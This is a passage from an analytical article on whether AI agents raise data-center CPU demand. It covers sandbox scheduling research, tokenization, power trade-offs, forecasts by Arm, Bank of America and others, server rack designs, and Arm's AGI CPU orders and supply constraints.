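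On many servers, CPU scheduling would achieve little because idle sandboxes fill the memory before the CPUs are fully used. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) removes sandboxes from memory between actions. The software keeps the transcript and files in storage and builds a new sandbox around them when the next action is ready. It leaves a sandbox in place if the agent still needs something running there, such as a web server under test.

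Rebuilding a sandbox takes time, so the software usually keeps idle ones while memory is plentiful. As memory fills up, it removes the largest idle sandboxes first. It also predicts how much memory each action will need and delays actions that won't fit. When memory is nearly full, it runs at most one sandbox whose memory use is still growing.

On a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, this reduced the time for a batch of reinforcement-learning tasks from 28.2 minutes to 11.8. Much of the gain came from preventing tasks from running out of memory and having to restart. With 16 gigabytes and twice as many vCPUs, the time fell only from 9.6 minutes to 9.3.

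Every task succeeded even in a burst whose combined peak memory was 8.6 times the machine's capacity, though that total counts all tasks submitted within ten seconds, including those still waiting to start. The method needs spare memory. Some tasks failed when the researchers shrank the emergency reserve to 5% of memory and the early-warning zone above it to 10% or less.

Chang and colleagues tested a simpler method, called state offloading, with a coding agent. If a model call lasted longer than a set time, their software moved the sandbox out of memory and brought it back before the next command. This reduced average memory use across all the sandboxes by a factor of 4.6, but peak use by a factor of only 2.1. Latency rose by less than 0.5%.

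The peak matters more to an operator that must not run out of memory. In the earlier estimate for a server with 128 cores and 512 gigabytes, memory ran out when 17 cores were busy. If 2.1 times as many sandboxes fit, about 36 cores (28%) would be busy, and at the full factor of 4.6, about 78 (61%) would be. Even the smaller gain would halve the number of servers the operator buys for their memory. Offloading during users' long pauses could save more, but Chang's experiment covered only the time spent waiting for the model.

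For agents that make many short calls, the overhead of restoring sandboxes could easily outweigh the benefit of freeing their memory, as on the commercial platform in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*.

### Keeping both kinds of chip busy

When many requests start together, they tend to need the CPU at the same time and then the accelerator at the same time, so each chip sits idle while the other works. Raj and colleagues developed a method called overlapped micro-batching to avoid this. It splits a batch of 128 requests into two groups of 64, roughly as many as the CPU can handle efficiently. When the first group moves on to the model, the second begins its CPU work. For the web assistant on the system with Nvidia's Grace CPU, this made the median request about 1.7 times as fast.

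Another test of the idea used requests that arrived at random. The usual limit on simultaneous requests is the number the GPU can use well, which was 256 in this test. At 13 new requests a second, that limit gave the 72-core CPU about three times as much work as it could handle. Lowering the limit to 64 let the same hardware finish 1.7 times as many requests. An operator could then serve the same users with about 40% fewer systems, but the number of cores per accelerator would stay the same because each system would have the same chips.

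Overlapping works only if there are spare cores. On a third system, with 16 cores, the researchers split a batch of 64 requests in two, and the first half finished in 26.4 seconds instead of 51.5. When they also overlapped the two halves, the first took 40.1 seconds because both were competing for the CPU.

Raj and colleagues' other method, mixed scheduling, is for services that handle both agents with heavy tools and plain chat requests. In a single queue, a burst of one kind of request delays the other, even when the chip the delayed requests need is free. Raj and colleagues gave CPU-heavy requests 64 places and GPU-heavy requests 128, and let either kind use another 32. When only a quarter of the requests were GPU-heavy, the median latency of GPU-heavy requests fell by a factor of up to 2.4 on the Intel Xeon system, while latency for CPU-heavy requests hardly changed.

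On the 16-core system, the same method made GPU-heavy requests up to 10 times as fast but raised total throughput by at most 6%, so mixed scheduling saves few core-seconds. It could still prevent an unnecessary purchase, because an operator who sees chat users waiting behind agents might otherwise buy more CPUs.

### Avoiding or moving CPU work

Agents often repeat work that another agent has just done. Chang and colleagues applied a cache to a day's records from the web-search service, reusing any result less than ten minutes old. The cache removed 35.2% of redundant searches and cut total search time by 19.3%, or about 27 hours. A longer limit would remove more searches but return older results. For an office assistant that downloads web pages, a similar cache removed 11.65% of redundant downloads.

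These caches mostly reduce CPU work at other companies, since an outside service runs the searches. Chang and colleagues suggest also caching the text extracted from pages, which would reduce the operator's own CPU work. Sharing cached results is harder when they are private, because one customer's agent must not receive an answer based on another customer's documents.

Operators can also move tokenization from the CPU to the GPU. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte et al., 2026) compared tokenizers in a frontend, the software that receives requests for a group of GPUs. Each request had about 121,000 tokens, and 99% of requests had to meet a two-second target.

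| Tokenizer | Where it runs | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Default | CPU | 18.5 |
| TokTier, by Zhang and Cao | CPU and GPU | 111 |
| gigatoken | CPU | 296 |
| GraphTok, by Siavashi and colleagues | GPU | 518 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the default tokenizer with gigatoken, which doesn't require a GPU and raised the rate 16-fold. Moving the work to the GPU raised it by another factor of 1.75. Buying more CPUs would have helped much less. In a separate test of the default tokenizer, 90 busy CPUs handled only 45 requests a second, or two CPU-seconds per request, because they slowed one another down. At the starting example's four requests a second per accelerator, that would occupy eight CPUs per accelerator. With gigatoken, the 96-CPU host used at most a third of a CPU-second per request, or little more than one CPU per accelerator.

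Switching to a faster tokenizer can greatly reduce the number of CPUs an operator needs, but the savings are very small if its current tokenizer is already fast. Tokenizers also slow down when they share cores with other work. The default tokenizer took 27 times as long when it shared four cores with a document search as it did alone. An operator that fills its head nodes with agents' tools could therefore need somewhat fewer CPUs but delay every request to its accelerators.

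### Lending idle cores to other work

Idle cores can also run programs unrelated to agents. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* describes a system called Agora that does this, built by Yang and colleagues, who studied agents in Microsoft's cloud. The operator needs other useful work that can run beside the agents, which get no faster and still need the same number of cores. The company has to buy fewer CPUs for everything else, however, which would hurt CPU sales as much as reducing the number that agents need.

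Using a chip's idle cores adds less than a proportional amount of computing capacity, because all the cores share one power budget. Stolet, Peter and Kaufmann (2026), in *Idle Cycles Are Not Wasted Cycles*, ran matrix multiplication on a 96-core AMD processor. With every core busy, each did 47% of the work it could do alone, so the chip did the work of about 45 cores at full speed. If agents keep 14 of the cores busy, filling the other 82 raises the chip's total output by the work of roughly 31 full-speed cores and slows the agents down.

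Matrix multiplication uses a lot of power, and the loss would be smaller for programs that often wait for memory or disks. Stolet and colleagues also argue mainly against moving cores between programs within microseconds, while an agent may wait several seconds for its model. In their tests, a program that worked for one second and then gave up its cores for nine reduced the other program's throughput by only 5.7%. Harvesting should therefore work well for agents, though a chip at 15% utilization has less than 85% of its capacity left.

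### Cheaper agents and more use

Haas could reply that this software makes agents cheaper, so people will use them more, which economists call a rebound effect. If software raises utilization from 5% to 15% and the number of agent steps then triples, the operator needs as many cores as before. In the starting example, 12 steps a second instead of 4 would keep 48 cores busy and require 320 at 15% utilization. The number of cores per accelerator stays the same only if each accelerator completes three times as many steps. If the operator instead buys three times as many accelerators, it needs as many cores in total as before, but only 107 per accelerator.

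Whether cheaper CPUs could triple the use of agents depends on the CPUs' share of the total cost. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Li and colleagues found that sandboxes' CPU and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. If software cuts the sandbox cost by two-thirds, a task becomes 11%, 22% or 49% cheaper, respectively. People might conceivably use agents three times as much at half the price, but they are very unlikely to do so for an 11% discount. With an expensive model, greater use would therefore probably offset only a small part of the CPU saving.

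Cheaper models could increase use much more. Li and colleagues found that, among models scoring at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the lowest listed price was $4.50 per million tokens for those released in November 2025 and $0.11 for those released in July 2026. Amazon's price for a sandbox's CPU and memory stayed about the same. Li and colleagues didn't measure how use responded. If use grows because models are cheaper, demand for CPUs will rise, and better scheduling software will only make the rise smaller.

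Higher utilization can also reduce the number of cores only so far, while growth in use has no obvious limit. An operator at 5% utilization can cut its cores by at most a factor of 20, and one at 50% by at most a factor of two, assuming neither keeps spare capacity for bursts. If the number of agent steps doubles every year, tripling utilization delays the need for more cores by about 19 months.

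## Forecasts and server designs

According to Arm's transcript of the launch, Haas estimated that agents would quadruple the number of CPU cores in a one-gigawatt AI data center, from about 30 million to 120 million, counting both head nodes and CPU racks. Better software could, however, let operators do more with the cores they already have.

### How Arm reached 120 million cores

Haas said the number came from Arm's own calculations and might be "a little bit light", but he didn't show the calculations. In the press release, Arm forecasts "more than 4x the current CPU capacity per GW", with a footnote that reads only "Based on estimates". A new core usually does more work than an old one, so four times the capacity could take fewer than four times the cores. Arm has kept using both measures. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Haas on capacity, while Converge Digest's *Arm Targets AI Data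 Centers With AGI CPU Strategy* (2026) gave Arm's estimate in cores.

In the interview with Thompson, Haas spoke more loosely of "4x-ing or 5x-ing or 6x-ing the CPUs" in a data center. Six times 30 million cores is 180 million, 50% more than the forecast. He gave no reason for the wider range, so it is probably best read as a figure of speech.

Asked at the investor session how its CPU could save up to $10 billion per gigawatt, Arm partly explained its method. According to its transcript, Arm started with about $50 billion of spending on a one-gigawatt data center, raised the number of cores from 30 million to 120 million, and assumed that its chips use about half the power of x86 chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion pays for 200 megawatts. Divided among 120 million cores, that is 1.7 watts per core, which matches the difference between the AGI CPU's 2.2 watts per core and the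 3.9 watts of the 128-core Intel Xeon that The Next Platform compared it with.

Arm therefore seems to have compared the rated power of the chips alone, without their memory or fans. The saving is also relative to a hypothetical data center with 120 million x86 cores. The $10 billion figure is not evidence for the fourfold rise, because Arm assumed that rise when calculating it.

### The power CPUs would take from accelerators

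Haas wants the extra cores to fit "in that same power envelope", so any power they use has to come from something else on the site. How much they use depends on whether one counts only the chip or the whole rack. The AGI CPU is rated at 300 watts for 136 cores, or 2.2 watts per core. Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* describes an air-cooled rack of 30 blades with two chips each, or 8,160 cores in 36 kilowatts, which is 4.4 watts per core. In October, Udinmwen reported a more recent configuration with up to 23 AGI CPU servers in a 24-kilowatt rack, which is 3.8 watts per core if each server has two chips.

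| Basis | Watts per core | 30 million cores | 120 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only | 2.2 | 66 MW (7% of the site) | 265 MW (26%) |
| 24-kilowatt rack | 3.8 | 115 MW (12%) | 460 MW (46%) |
| 36-kilowatt rack | 4.4 | 132 MW (13%) | 529 MW (53%) |

The lowest row of figures is too low because it leaves out power for memory, networking and cooling. The highest is probably too high, because it uses the 36 kilowatts the rack can supply, and the rack's 60 chips account for only 18 of those. Awad said at the launch that a liquid-cooled version with 336 chips uses about half of its 200 kilowatts. But at 300 watts each, the chips alone would draw 101 kilowatts, so he seems to have left out the rack's memory, which is more than a petabyte. With 12 memory modules per chip at an assumed 10 watts each, the rack would draw about 141 kilowatts, or 3.1 watts per core. By that estimate, 120 million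 cores would use 37% of the site's power.

The chip's own power rating is also in some doubt. A journalist pointed out at the launch that Arm's product brief gave a maximum of 420 watts. According to Arm's transcript, Awad said this could be a typo and that the chip "certainly doesn't go that high".

Going from 30 million cores to 120 million would therefore take between 20% and 40% of the site's power away from accelerators. Haas told Thompson that operators don't want to give up "one ounce" of accelerator power, and he offered Arm's efficiency as the answer. Efficiency would only partly solve the problem, because four times as many cores at half the power each still use twice as much power as before. A sixfold rise in cores would need 397 megawatts for the chips alone. By the rating of the 36-kilowatt rack, it would need 794 megawatts, which would leave little of the gigawatt for accelerators.

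Adding CPU cores would leave less power for accelerators, so the number of cores per accelerator would rise by a larger factor than the total number of cores. A site with 550,000 accelerators, the middle of The Next Platform's range, starts with about 55 cores for each. If accelerators and their supporting equipment get all the power that CPUs don't use, the site could power about 433,000 accelerators after the cores are added at 2.2 watts per core, or about 298,000 at 4.4 watts. It would then have 277 or 402 cores per accelerator, five to seven times as many as before.

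An operator would accept this only if the remaining accelerators did enough extra work to make up for the missing ones. Each would have to produce 1.27 times as much in the milder case and 1.84 times as much in the harsher one. That is possible only if a CPU shortage is already wasting at least 21% or 46% of accelerator capacity, respectively. Haas said the data center is "choking" but didn't say how much accelerator time it loses.

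The sizing formula also suggests that Arm's number is much too high for the agents that researchers have measured so far. If the original 55 cores keep doing their existing work, agents would have 222 or 347 cores per accelerator. With 32 requests in progress, 8 seconds of model time per step and cores busy half the time, each step would have to use 28 or 43 core-seconds, but ordinary coding steps seem to need only 2 to 4. Arm's number could be right for a data center full of agents that rebuild large programs, or for accelerators several times as fast. It could also include network and database work, which the formula omits.

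Operators can reduce this trade-off. Idle cores use less than their rated power, so an operator could install more of them than the site could run at full load, as long as the agents' bursts don't coincide. It could also put sandboxes in another data center with spare power, since the extra distance would hardly slow most coding agents. Either choice would lead to CPU sales, but the second would not add cores to the AI data center.

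### Chips, cores and dollars

Most other forecasts give a ratio of CPUs to accelerators. According to 凤凰网's *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？* (2026), Bank of America's analysts expect about one CPU for every four GPUs in training, one for every two when models answer questions, and close to one for each GPU with agents. The research firm Futurum also expects a return toward a one-to-one ratio. Two days after Arm's launch, Burke (2026) gave the older ratio as one CPU for every two or four accelerators in *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design*.

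| Forecaster | Date | Before agents | With agents | Unit | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | March 2026 | 30 million per gigawatt | 120 million per gigawatt | Cores | Sells CPUs and licenses designs |
| The Next Platform, converting Arm's figures | March 2026 | About 300,000 per gigawatt | Over 1 million per gigawatt | Chips | Trade publication |
| Burke | March 2026 | 1 per 2 to 4 accelerators | About 1 per accelerator | Chips | Futurum advises technology companies |
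| Bank of America | August 2026 | 1 per 4 GPUs | About 1 per GPU | Chips | Recommends AMD and Nvidia shares |

These forecasts are hard to compare because CPUs differ so much in their number of cores. One CPU per GPU means 88 cores per GPU with Nvidia's Vera and 256 with AMD's Venice. Arm's 120 million cores would require about 882,000 AGI CPUs, or two for each of the 433,000 accelerators in the milder case above. If Venice used the same power per core, 469,000 Venice chips would be enough, or about one per accelerator. Arm's forecast and Bank of America's could therefore describe the same data center.

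Counting servers gives a much higher ratio than counting chips. Burke calculated that 120 million cores in Arm's 36-kilowatt racks would mean nearly seven CPU servers for every GPU server. If each CPU server has two chips and each GPU server has eight GPUs, that is 14 CPUs for eight GPUs, or 1.75 to one. People in the industry also confuse cores with CPUs. In Arm's transcript of the investor session, Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan refers to "120 million CPU per GW", which would be 136 times as many chips as Arm forecast.

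The increase in CPU spending is small relative to the total cost of a data center. Arm told investors that chips comparable to its own sell for just under $2,000. At $2,000 each, AGI CPUs would cost about $0.4 billion for 30 million cores and $1.8 billion for 120 million, raising their share of a $50 billion data center from 0.9% to 3.5%. Using a broader measure, Bank of America expects CPUs to rise from less than 7% of spending on data center systems in 2024 and 2025 to about 10% in 2030. That is an increase of roughly half, although the bank's ratio of chips quadruples from training to agents.

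Spending patterns also explain why CPUs could seem obsolete even as their market grew. Bank of America estimates that CPUs fell from 74% of spending on data center computing chips in 2021 to 15% in 2025. The server CPU market still grew by 14% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the accelerator market grew by 139%.

### What the server designs show

Companies design servers years before they know exactly what customers will run on them, so a design is fairly good evidence of what the company expects. It is better evidence than a slogan because a wrong guess costs the company money.

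| Design | CPUs | CPU cores | GPUs | Cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX H100 server (Intel CPUs) | 2 | 112 | 8 | 14 |
| Nvidia rack with Grace CPUs | 36 | 2,592 | 72 | 36 |
| Nvidia rack with Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs | 36 | 3,168 | 72 | 44 |
| Nvidia Vera CPU rack | 256 | 22,528 | None | None |
| Arm air-cooled rack | 60 | 8,160 | None | None |
| Arm and Supermicro liquid-cooled rack | 336 | 45,696 | None | None |

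Cores per GPU have tripled since the DGX H100, but this gives Haas's argument only limited support because most of the increase came with Grace. Nvidia announced the Grace rack in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and it wanted a CPU with a very fast link to the GPUs and plenty of memory for them to share. From Grace to Vera, the number of CPUs per GPU stayed the same and the number of cores rose by only 22%, so Nvidia evidently didn't expect agents to need several times as many cores in the head node. Chung and colleagues warn of slowdowns below four to eight cores per GPU, and even the DGX H100 has more than that.

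Head nodes are weak evidence for Haas's argument because the number of accelerators determines how many are needed. Nvidia supplies 36 Vera CPUs with every rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, so selling more of these racks doesn't change the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Bank of America expects buyers to spend $180 billion on AI CPUs in 2030, half of it on head nodes, but much of that half would result from accelerator sales alone.

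Arm CPUs can also replace x86 chips in head nodes without adding to overall CPU demand. Google now pairs its latest AI accelerators with its own Arm-based Axion CPUs instead of x86 chips, and Haas said this brought "an 80% improvement" at half the power, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. The switch benefits Arm at the expense of Intel or AMD, but each accelerator already needed a host CPU.

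A separate CPU rack is an optional purchase, so an operator that buys one has decided that its head nodes and older servers are not enough. That is much closer to what Haas claims. Nvidia's 256-CPU rack therefore supports his argument better than any other design in the table, especially since Nvidia would normally prefer customers to spend their money and power on its GPUs. However, the fact that Nvidia offers the rack does not show that customers will buy it, and those who do could use it for databases or ordinary cloud software.

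The ratio of CPU racks to GPU racks that customers buy would be a good test of Arm's forecast. At 277 cores per GPU, each rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would need almost 17,000 cores beyond its own, equivalent to three-quarters of a Vera CPU rack or two of Arm's air-cooled racks. If operators install one CPU rack for every ten GPU racks, agents will have created a real market for CPUs, but one far smaller than Arm forecast.

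In mid-2026, Arm said Amazon intended to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for agents. Twenty million cores would take more than 100,000 chips, but at Arm's figure of 120 million cores per gigawatt, they would supply only a sixth of a one-gigawatt data center. Amazon has other CPUs as well, so this doesn't refute Arm's figure. It does suggest that a very large buyer can take agents seriously without planning to nearly quadruple the number of cores at every site.

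AMD has gone furthest in combining the two kinds of rack. Its technology chief, Mark Papermaster, argued at a conference in July that agents rely more on CPUs (Constantin, 2026, *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*). In October the company presented Helion, a rack for agents with up to 32,768 CPU cores and 16 GPUs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*). That is 2,048 cores per GPU, but the ratio for a whole data center would depend on its other racks. For example, one Helion rack beside four racks of 72 GPUs would provide about 108 Helion cores for each of the 304 GPUs.

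### Whether Vera leaves room for the AGI CPU

Haas told Thompson that there is "ample space" for both Vera and the AGI CPU. He said Nvidia designed Vera to feed its Rubin GPUs over a very fast direct link, and that a liquid-cooled Vera rack will often stand next to a liquid-cooled GPU rack. He added that air-cooled racks can go elsewhere in the building, in space that operators might not have used for CPUs before. Arm's first deployment with Meta is an air-cooled rack, smaller than Nvidia's.

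The difference in cooling matters because an operator can put an air-cooled rack in an older hall without installing pipes. But floor space rarely limits an AI data center. Haas himself says the limit is power, and a 36-kilowatt rack draws on the same gigawatt as everything else, wherever it is placed. The difference may also be temporary, since Haas said Arm would offer liquid cooling to customers who want it, and Supermicro already has a liquid-cooled design.

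The direct link to the GPU sets Vera apart as a head node, but it matters much less in a separate CPU rack, because sandboxes and accelerators mostly exchange short pieces of text over the ordinary network. There Vera and Arm's chip do the same job, and a customer that fills its need for sandboxes with Vera has less reason to buy from Arm. At the investor session, Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked Arm how it could be confident that its chip wouldn't replace sales of Nvidia's. Arm replied, according to its transcript, that neither product had existed a month earlier, which "tells you just about how big this market is".

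Two launches in a month show that two companies expect a large market, but not that it is large enough for both. Arm has little reason to worry about the outcome, however. If a customer chooses Nvidia's rack, Arm loses a chip sale but still collects royalties on Vera, and the purchase still supports Haas's claim that agents need more CPUs.

AMD is a more serious threat to Arm's position. Bank of America estimates that a rack of AMD's current 192-core EPYC chips does 2.37 times as much agent work as a rack of Vera, and that Venice will raise this to 3.3 times. AMD is the bank's favorite CPU stock, so its estimate warrants the same caution as Arm's own comparisons with x86.

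### Analysts who doubt the forecasts

Burke accepts that agents need more CPUs but is wary of Arm's forecast. He points out that CPUs would use most of a data center's power, the reverse of how companies have designed AI data centers so far. He suggests that the forecast may reflect the needs of Meta, whose recommendation systems choose what billions of people see. If so, Arm has generalized to the whole industry from one customer's unusual workload, much of which is unrelated to agents.

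Haas supports his case for the growing role of CPUs by citing Raj, Wang and Krishna's finding that tools took up to 90.6% of latency. But a share of elapsed time can't establish his forecast that each GPU needs a whole CPU.

Thomas (2026), in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, reports that other analysts question whether separate racks will save as much as their makers expect. They think that moving agents away from the GPUs could keep the GPUs busier, but that the extra demands on the network might complicate deployment and reduce the savings. Copying sandbox images, code and documents to thousands of sandboxes could strain the network, particularly when a training run starts them all at once. Helion's power use is also an open question because, according to Udinmwen, AMD's presentation did not cover power or cooling.

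The forecasts have also moved quickly. Bank of America raised its estimate of the 2030 server CPU market by more than a fifth in August, and Arm's executives suggested that their fourfold figure was too low the same day they published it. These upward revisions could mean that demand keeps exceeding expectations or, equally, that nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Burke expects better evidence 12 to 18 months after the launch, between March and September 2027, once Meta, OpenAI and Arm's other early customers have measurements from systems in daily use.

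## Orders, sales and supply

Customers are deciding how many CPUs to order before they have measurements from daily use. Arm's statements about these orders are easy to misread because they mix several quantities. Demand is what customers say they would like to buy, and secured supply is what manufacturers have agreed to make. A purchase order is firmer than a forecast, though its terms may let the customer cancel. Arm earns revenue only when it delivers the chips.

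### From $1 billion to $2 billion

At the launch in March 2026, Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, told investors that the company had "line of sight" to $1 billion of AGI CPU revenue in fiscal 2028 (April 2027 to March 2028), according to Arm's transcript. By early May, customers wanted more than $2 billion worth of chips over fiscal 2027 and 2028, but Arm kept its revenue outlook at $1 billion. StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* attributes the unchanged outlook to limited capacity for wafers, memory and packaging. Haas said that supply became a problem beyond the first $1 billion of orders, according to Quartz (2026).

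In July, Haas said that initial chips had reached several customers and that Arm had secured enough manufacturing capacity for the first $1 billion, according to Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In September, he told CNBC's Jim Cramer that he was more confident of reaching $2 billion than in July, according to 金融界's *CPU文艺复兴”正在上演! Arm(ARM.US)更有信心兑现20亿美元展望，AI智能体掀起CPU需求巨浪* (2026). When Arm reported its latest results on 4 November, it had purchase orders from several customers extending through 2027 and was more confident of earning up to $2 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026).

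| 2026 | Customer demand | Secured supply | Revenue outlook to March 2028 | Commercial deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| May | Over $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| July | Over $2 billion | $1 billion, with more under negotiation | $1 billion, possibly more | None, only initial chips |
| November | Purchase orders through 2027 | Expanding | Up to $2 billion | Due January to March 2027 |

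More than seven months after the launch, Arm had therefore sold almost none of its own chips. Arm said any shipments between October and December would not be significant, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*. The earlier figure of "over $2 billion" was a minimum for demand, while "up to $2 billion" is a maximum for revenue.

At the March investor session, David Gibson of MST Financial asked whether customers had committed to minimum volumes and fixed prices. Haas answered that Child would not have let him show numbers he lacked confidence in, but didn't describe the terms. The purchase orders announced in November are stronger evidence of customer commitment than that answer.

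Even $2 billion is a small amount in this market. At just under $2,000 a chip, it would buy about a million AGI CPUs, with 136 million cores in total. Arm forecasts that a single one-gigawatt data center running many agents would need nearly that many cores. Vivek Arya of Bank of America put the CPU market at $50 billion when he questioned Haas in July, so $1 billion a year would be about 2% of it. Arm's orders show that customers want this particular chip, but they are too small to establish how many CPUs the industry needs.

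It is also unclear how much of the demand comes from agents. According to Dolphin Research, an investor information service, Haas said the increase in May came from new customers and from customers named at the launch, who had raised their forecasts. In an interview summarized by Fox, he attributed the demand largely to agents. But when an analyst asked in July what customers would use the chip for, Haas said Cerebras and OpenAI wanted it largely for head nodes, and Meta and Cloudflare wanted it for both agents and general-purpose servers.

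OpenAI's place in that list is surprising because its executive Kevin Weil spoke at the launch about agents running tools in containers, which is not head-node work. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, is a better example for Haas because it has chosen the chip for exactly the work he describes. 金融界 reports that the company is bringing to market agent sandboxes that run on the AGI CPU, although the number of chips is unknown.

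### The $15 billion target

Arm expects the AGI CPU to bring in about $15 billion a year by fiscal 2031, according to Converge Digest. Child told investors in March that revenue would roughly double in fiscal 2029 and again in fiscal 2030, then slightly more than double in fiscal 2031. From $1 billion in fiscal 2028, three doublings would give only $8 billion, and reaching $15 billion would require revenue to multiply by about 2.5 each year. If Arm earned $2 billion in fiscal 2028, three doublings would give $16 billion. The extra demand that appeared in May therefore makes the target look more consistent with Child's growth rates, but only if Arm can supply it.

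Some of the growth would come from higher prices. Arm told investors that later generations of chips might cost up to twice the current price, depending on how many cores they have. Annual revenue of $15 billion would require sales of 7.5 million chips at $2,000 each, but only 3.75 million at $4,000. At the higher price, revenue could rise fifteenfold from fiscal 2028 while the number of chips sold rose 7.5-fold.

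Arm has kept its target unchanged even though estimates of the whole market have grown. In March, when most forecasters expected annual spending on data center CPUs to reach $50 billion to $60 billion by the end of the decade, Arm expected about $100 billion. AMD has since forecast $220 billion, and a 15% share of that would bring Arm $33 billion. Child said in July that revenue could be much higher if the market became that large, but that Arm was concentrating on supply for the next two years. That is a sensible reason not to raise a target that already requires such rapid growth.

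### Memory and manufacturing capacity

Haas told Thompson shortly after the launch that he was more worried about memory than about TSMC's capacity. The partner that helps Arm turn its design into a finished chip had secured additional production at TSMC. Memory was harder to get, which limited the forecast Arm gave investors.

Arm sells only the processor, so customers have to find their own memory. If they can't get it, the chip is useless to them, however good its price. The liquid-cooled rack described earlier has more than a petabyte of memory for 336 chips, or about 3 terabytes per chip. At an assumed price of $5 per gigabyte, each chip's memory would cost $15,000, more than seven times as much as the processor.

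According to Haas, the memory shortage began when memory makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that accelerators use. Demand for CPUs then made it worse, because every additional server also needs ordinary memory. Agents that keep thousands of sandboxes open would need even more.

Later comments from Arm give less support to the idea that memory is the main limit. At the March investor session, Eric Hayes, who runs Arm's operations, said the company's volumes were small for its suppliers and "very easy" for them to provide. In July, Arya asked what was stopping Arm from getting another $1 billion worth of chips. Haas replied that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million of extra supply, and named memory, test equipment, wafers and substrates (the small boards that hold chips) as constraints.

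Arm buys all of these for its customers except memory. If memory had been the only obstacle, Arm could have arranged to make the extra chips and left customers to look for it. But Arm was still negotiating for manufacturing capacity, which suggests that the chips themselves were scarce too. Haas's view that memory would run out first may have been right in March, but by July several parts of the supply chain seem to have been short at once.

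Arm is also new to this competition. Wang (2026), in *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion*, notes that selling finished processors makes the company compete directly for wafers and memory. According to AlphaSense, Arm acknowledged in November that AMD had bought capacity and had long-standing relationships with suppliers. A customer that prefers Arm's chip may still buy AMD's because AMD can deliver it.

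Child expects the shortage to ease in 2028 and 2029. He cited estimates that wafer capacity would grow by 70% to 100%, and memory capacity by even more. Until then, Arm's revenue will depend more on how much its suppliers can make than on customer demand. Holloway (2026), in *Arm CEO*, reports that supply, not demand, limits Arm's revenue from the chip.

Electricity may also become a limit. Arm cites a forecast that data centers worldwide will be short of 38 gigawatts of power through 2028. The shortage gives customers a good reason to choose efficient CPUs, but a data center that never gets a power connection won't buy any. The shortage could therefore increase Arm's market share while reducing the total number of chips sold.

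### CPU sales at AMD, Intel and Nvidia

Data center sales at the larger CPU makers are a broader test of Haas's claim. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD's data center revenue was $6.7 billion, up 107% from a year earlier, according to 金融界. Revenue at Intel's data center and AI business was about $6.3 billion, up 59%.

AMD's figure combines EPYC CPUs with Instinct accelerators, so it doesn't show how fast CPU sales grew. Its data center revenue a year earlier must have been about $3.2 billion. If CPUs brought in $2 billion of that and $3.2 billion of the later $6.7 billion, CPU revenue would have grown by 60% while accelerator revenue nearly tripled. With a different split, CPU growth could be much higher or lower. AMD's results are consistent with Lisa Su's remark in March that customers had under-forecast their need for CPUs, but they don't confirm it.

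Intel's result is better evidence because its data center business consists mostly of Xeon CPUs. That business grew 59%, far above the 14% a year that Bank of America estimated for the server CPU market from 2022 to 2025. Intel had been losing server customers to AMD and Arm for years, so most of the rise probably came from a rapid increase in CPU spending rather than a gain in market share.

Haas told investors that Nvidia's Huang expected Vera to become a multibillion-dollar business. Only revenue from separate CPU racks would support Haas's claim, since sales of head nodes follow sales of GPUs.

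### Revenue, prices and units

More revenue doesn't necessarily mean more chips sold. If Intel's average price rose by 25%, for example, its 59% revenue growth would need only 27% more chips. Prices can rise because buyers are competing for scarce chips, because wafers and packaging cost more, or because each chip has more cores. Haas said in July that Arm was still working out how its suppliers' cost increases would affect its own prices.

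Higher CPU prices can be consistent with Haas's argument. If agents make customers want more CPUs than manufacturers can produce, prices will rise even though the number of chips barely changes. But prices could rise just as much without any increase in CPU demand, if manufacturers used so much capacity for accelerators that fewer CPUs reached the market. Figures for the number of CPUs sold would help distinguish these cases.

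Arm reports that its partners had shipped 1.5 billion cores based on Neoverse, Arm's family of data center designs, by July 2026. The first billion took six years and the last 500 million took nine months, an increase from an average of about 14 million cores a month to about 56 million. The comparison exaggerates the recent acceleration, because shipments were probably much lower at the start of those six years than at the end.

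These are also counts of cores, not chips. Cores are arguably the better measure for agents, since the agents' work runs on them. But core counts are less useful for predicting how many chips, boards or racks customers will buy, because newer chips tend to have more cores.

Arm's own revenue growth is also an imperfect measure of demand. In the quarter that ended in September, total revenue rose 27% to $1.44 billion. Licensing grew by 50% and royalties by only 8%, so licensing accounted for about five-sixths of the increase. In *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, Hsiao (2026) points out the same imbalance. Royalties are better evidence of demand because customers pay them on chips they have shipped, whereas they pay for licenses before they ship anything. In addition, $209 million of the licensing revenue came from an agreement with SoftBank,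 Arm's majority owner.

羅 (2026) reports in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* that Arm's royalties were $670 million, short of the $721 million analysts expected. High memory prices had reduced smartphone sales. The AI boom was thus helping Arm in data centers but hurting it in phones by using up memory.

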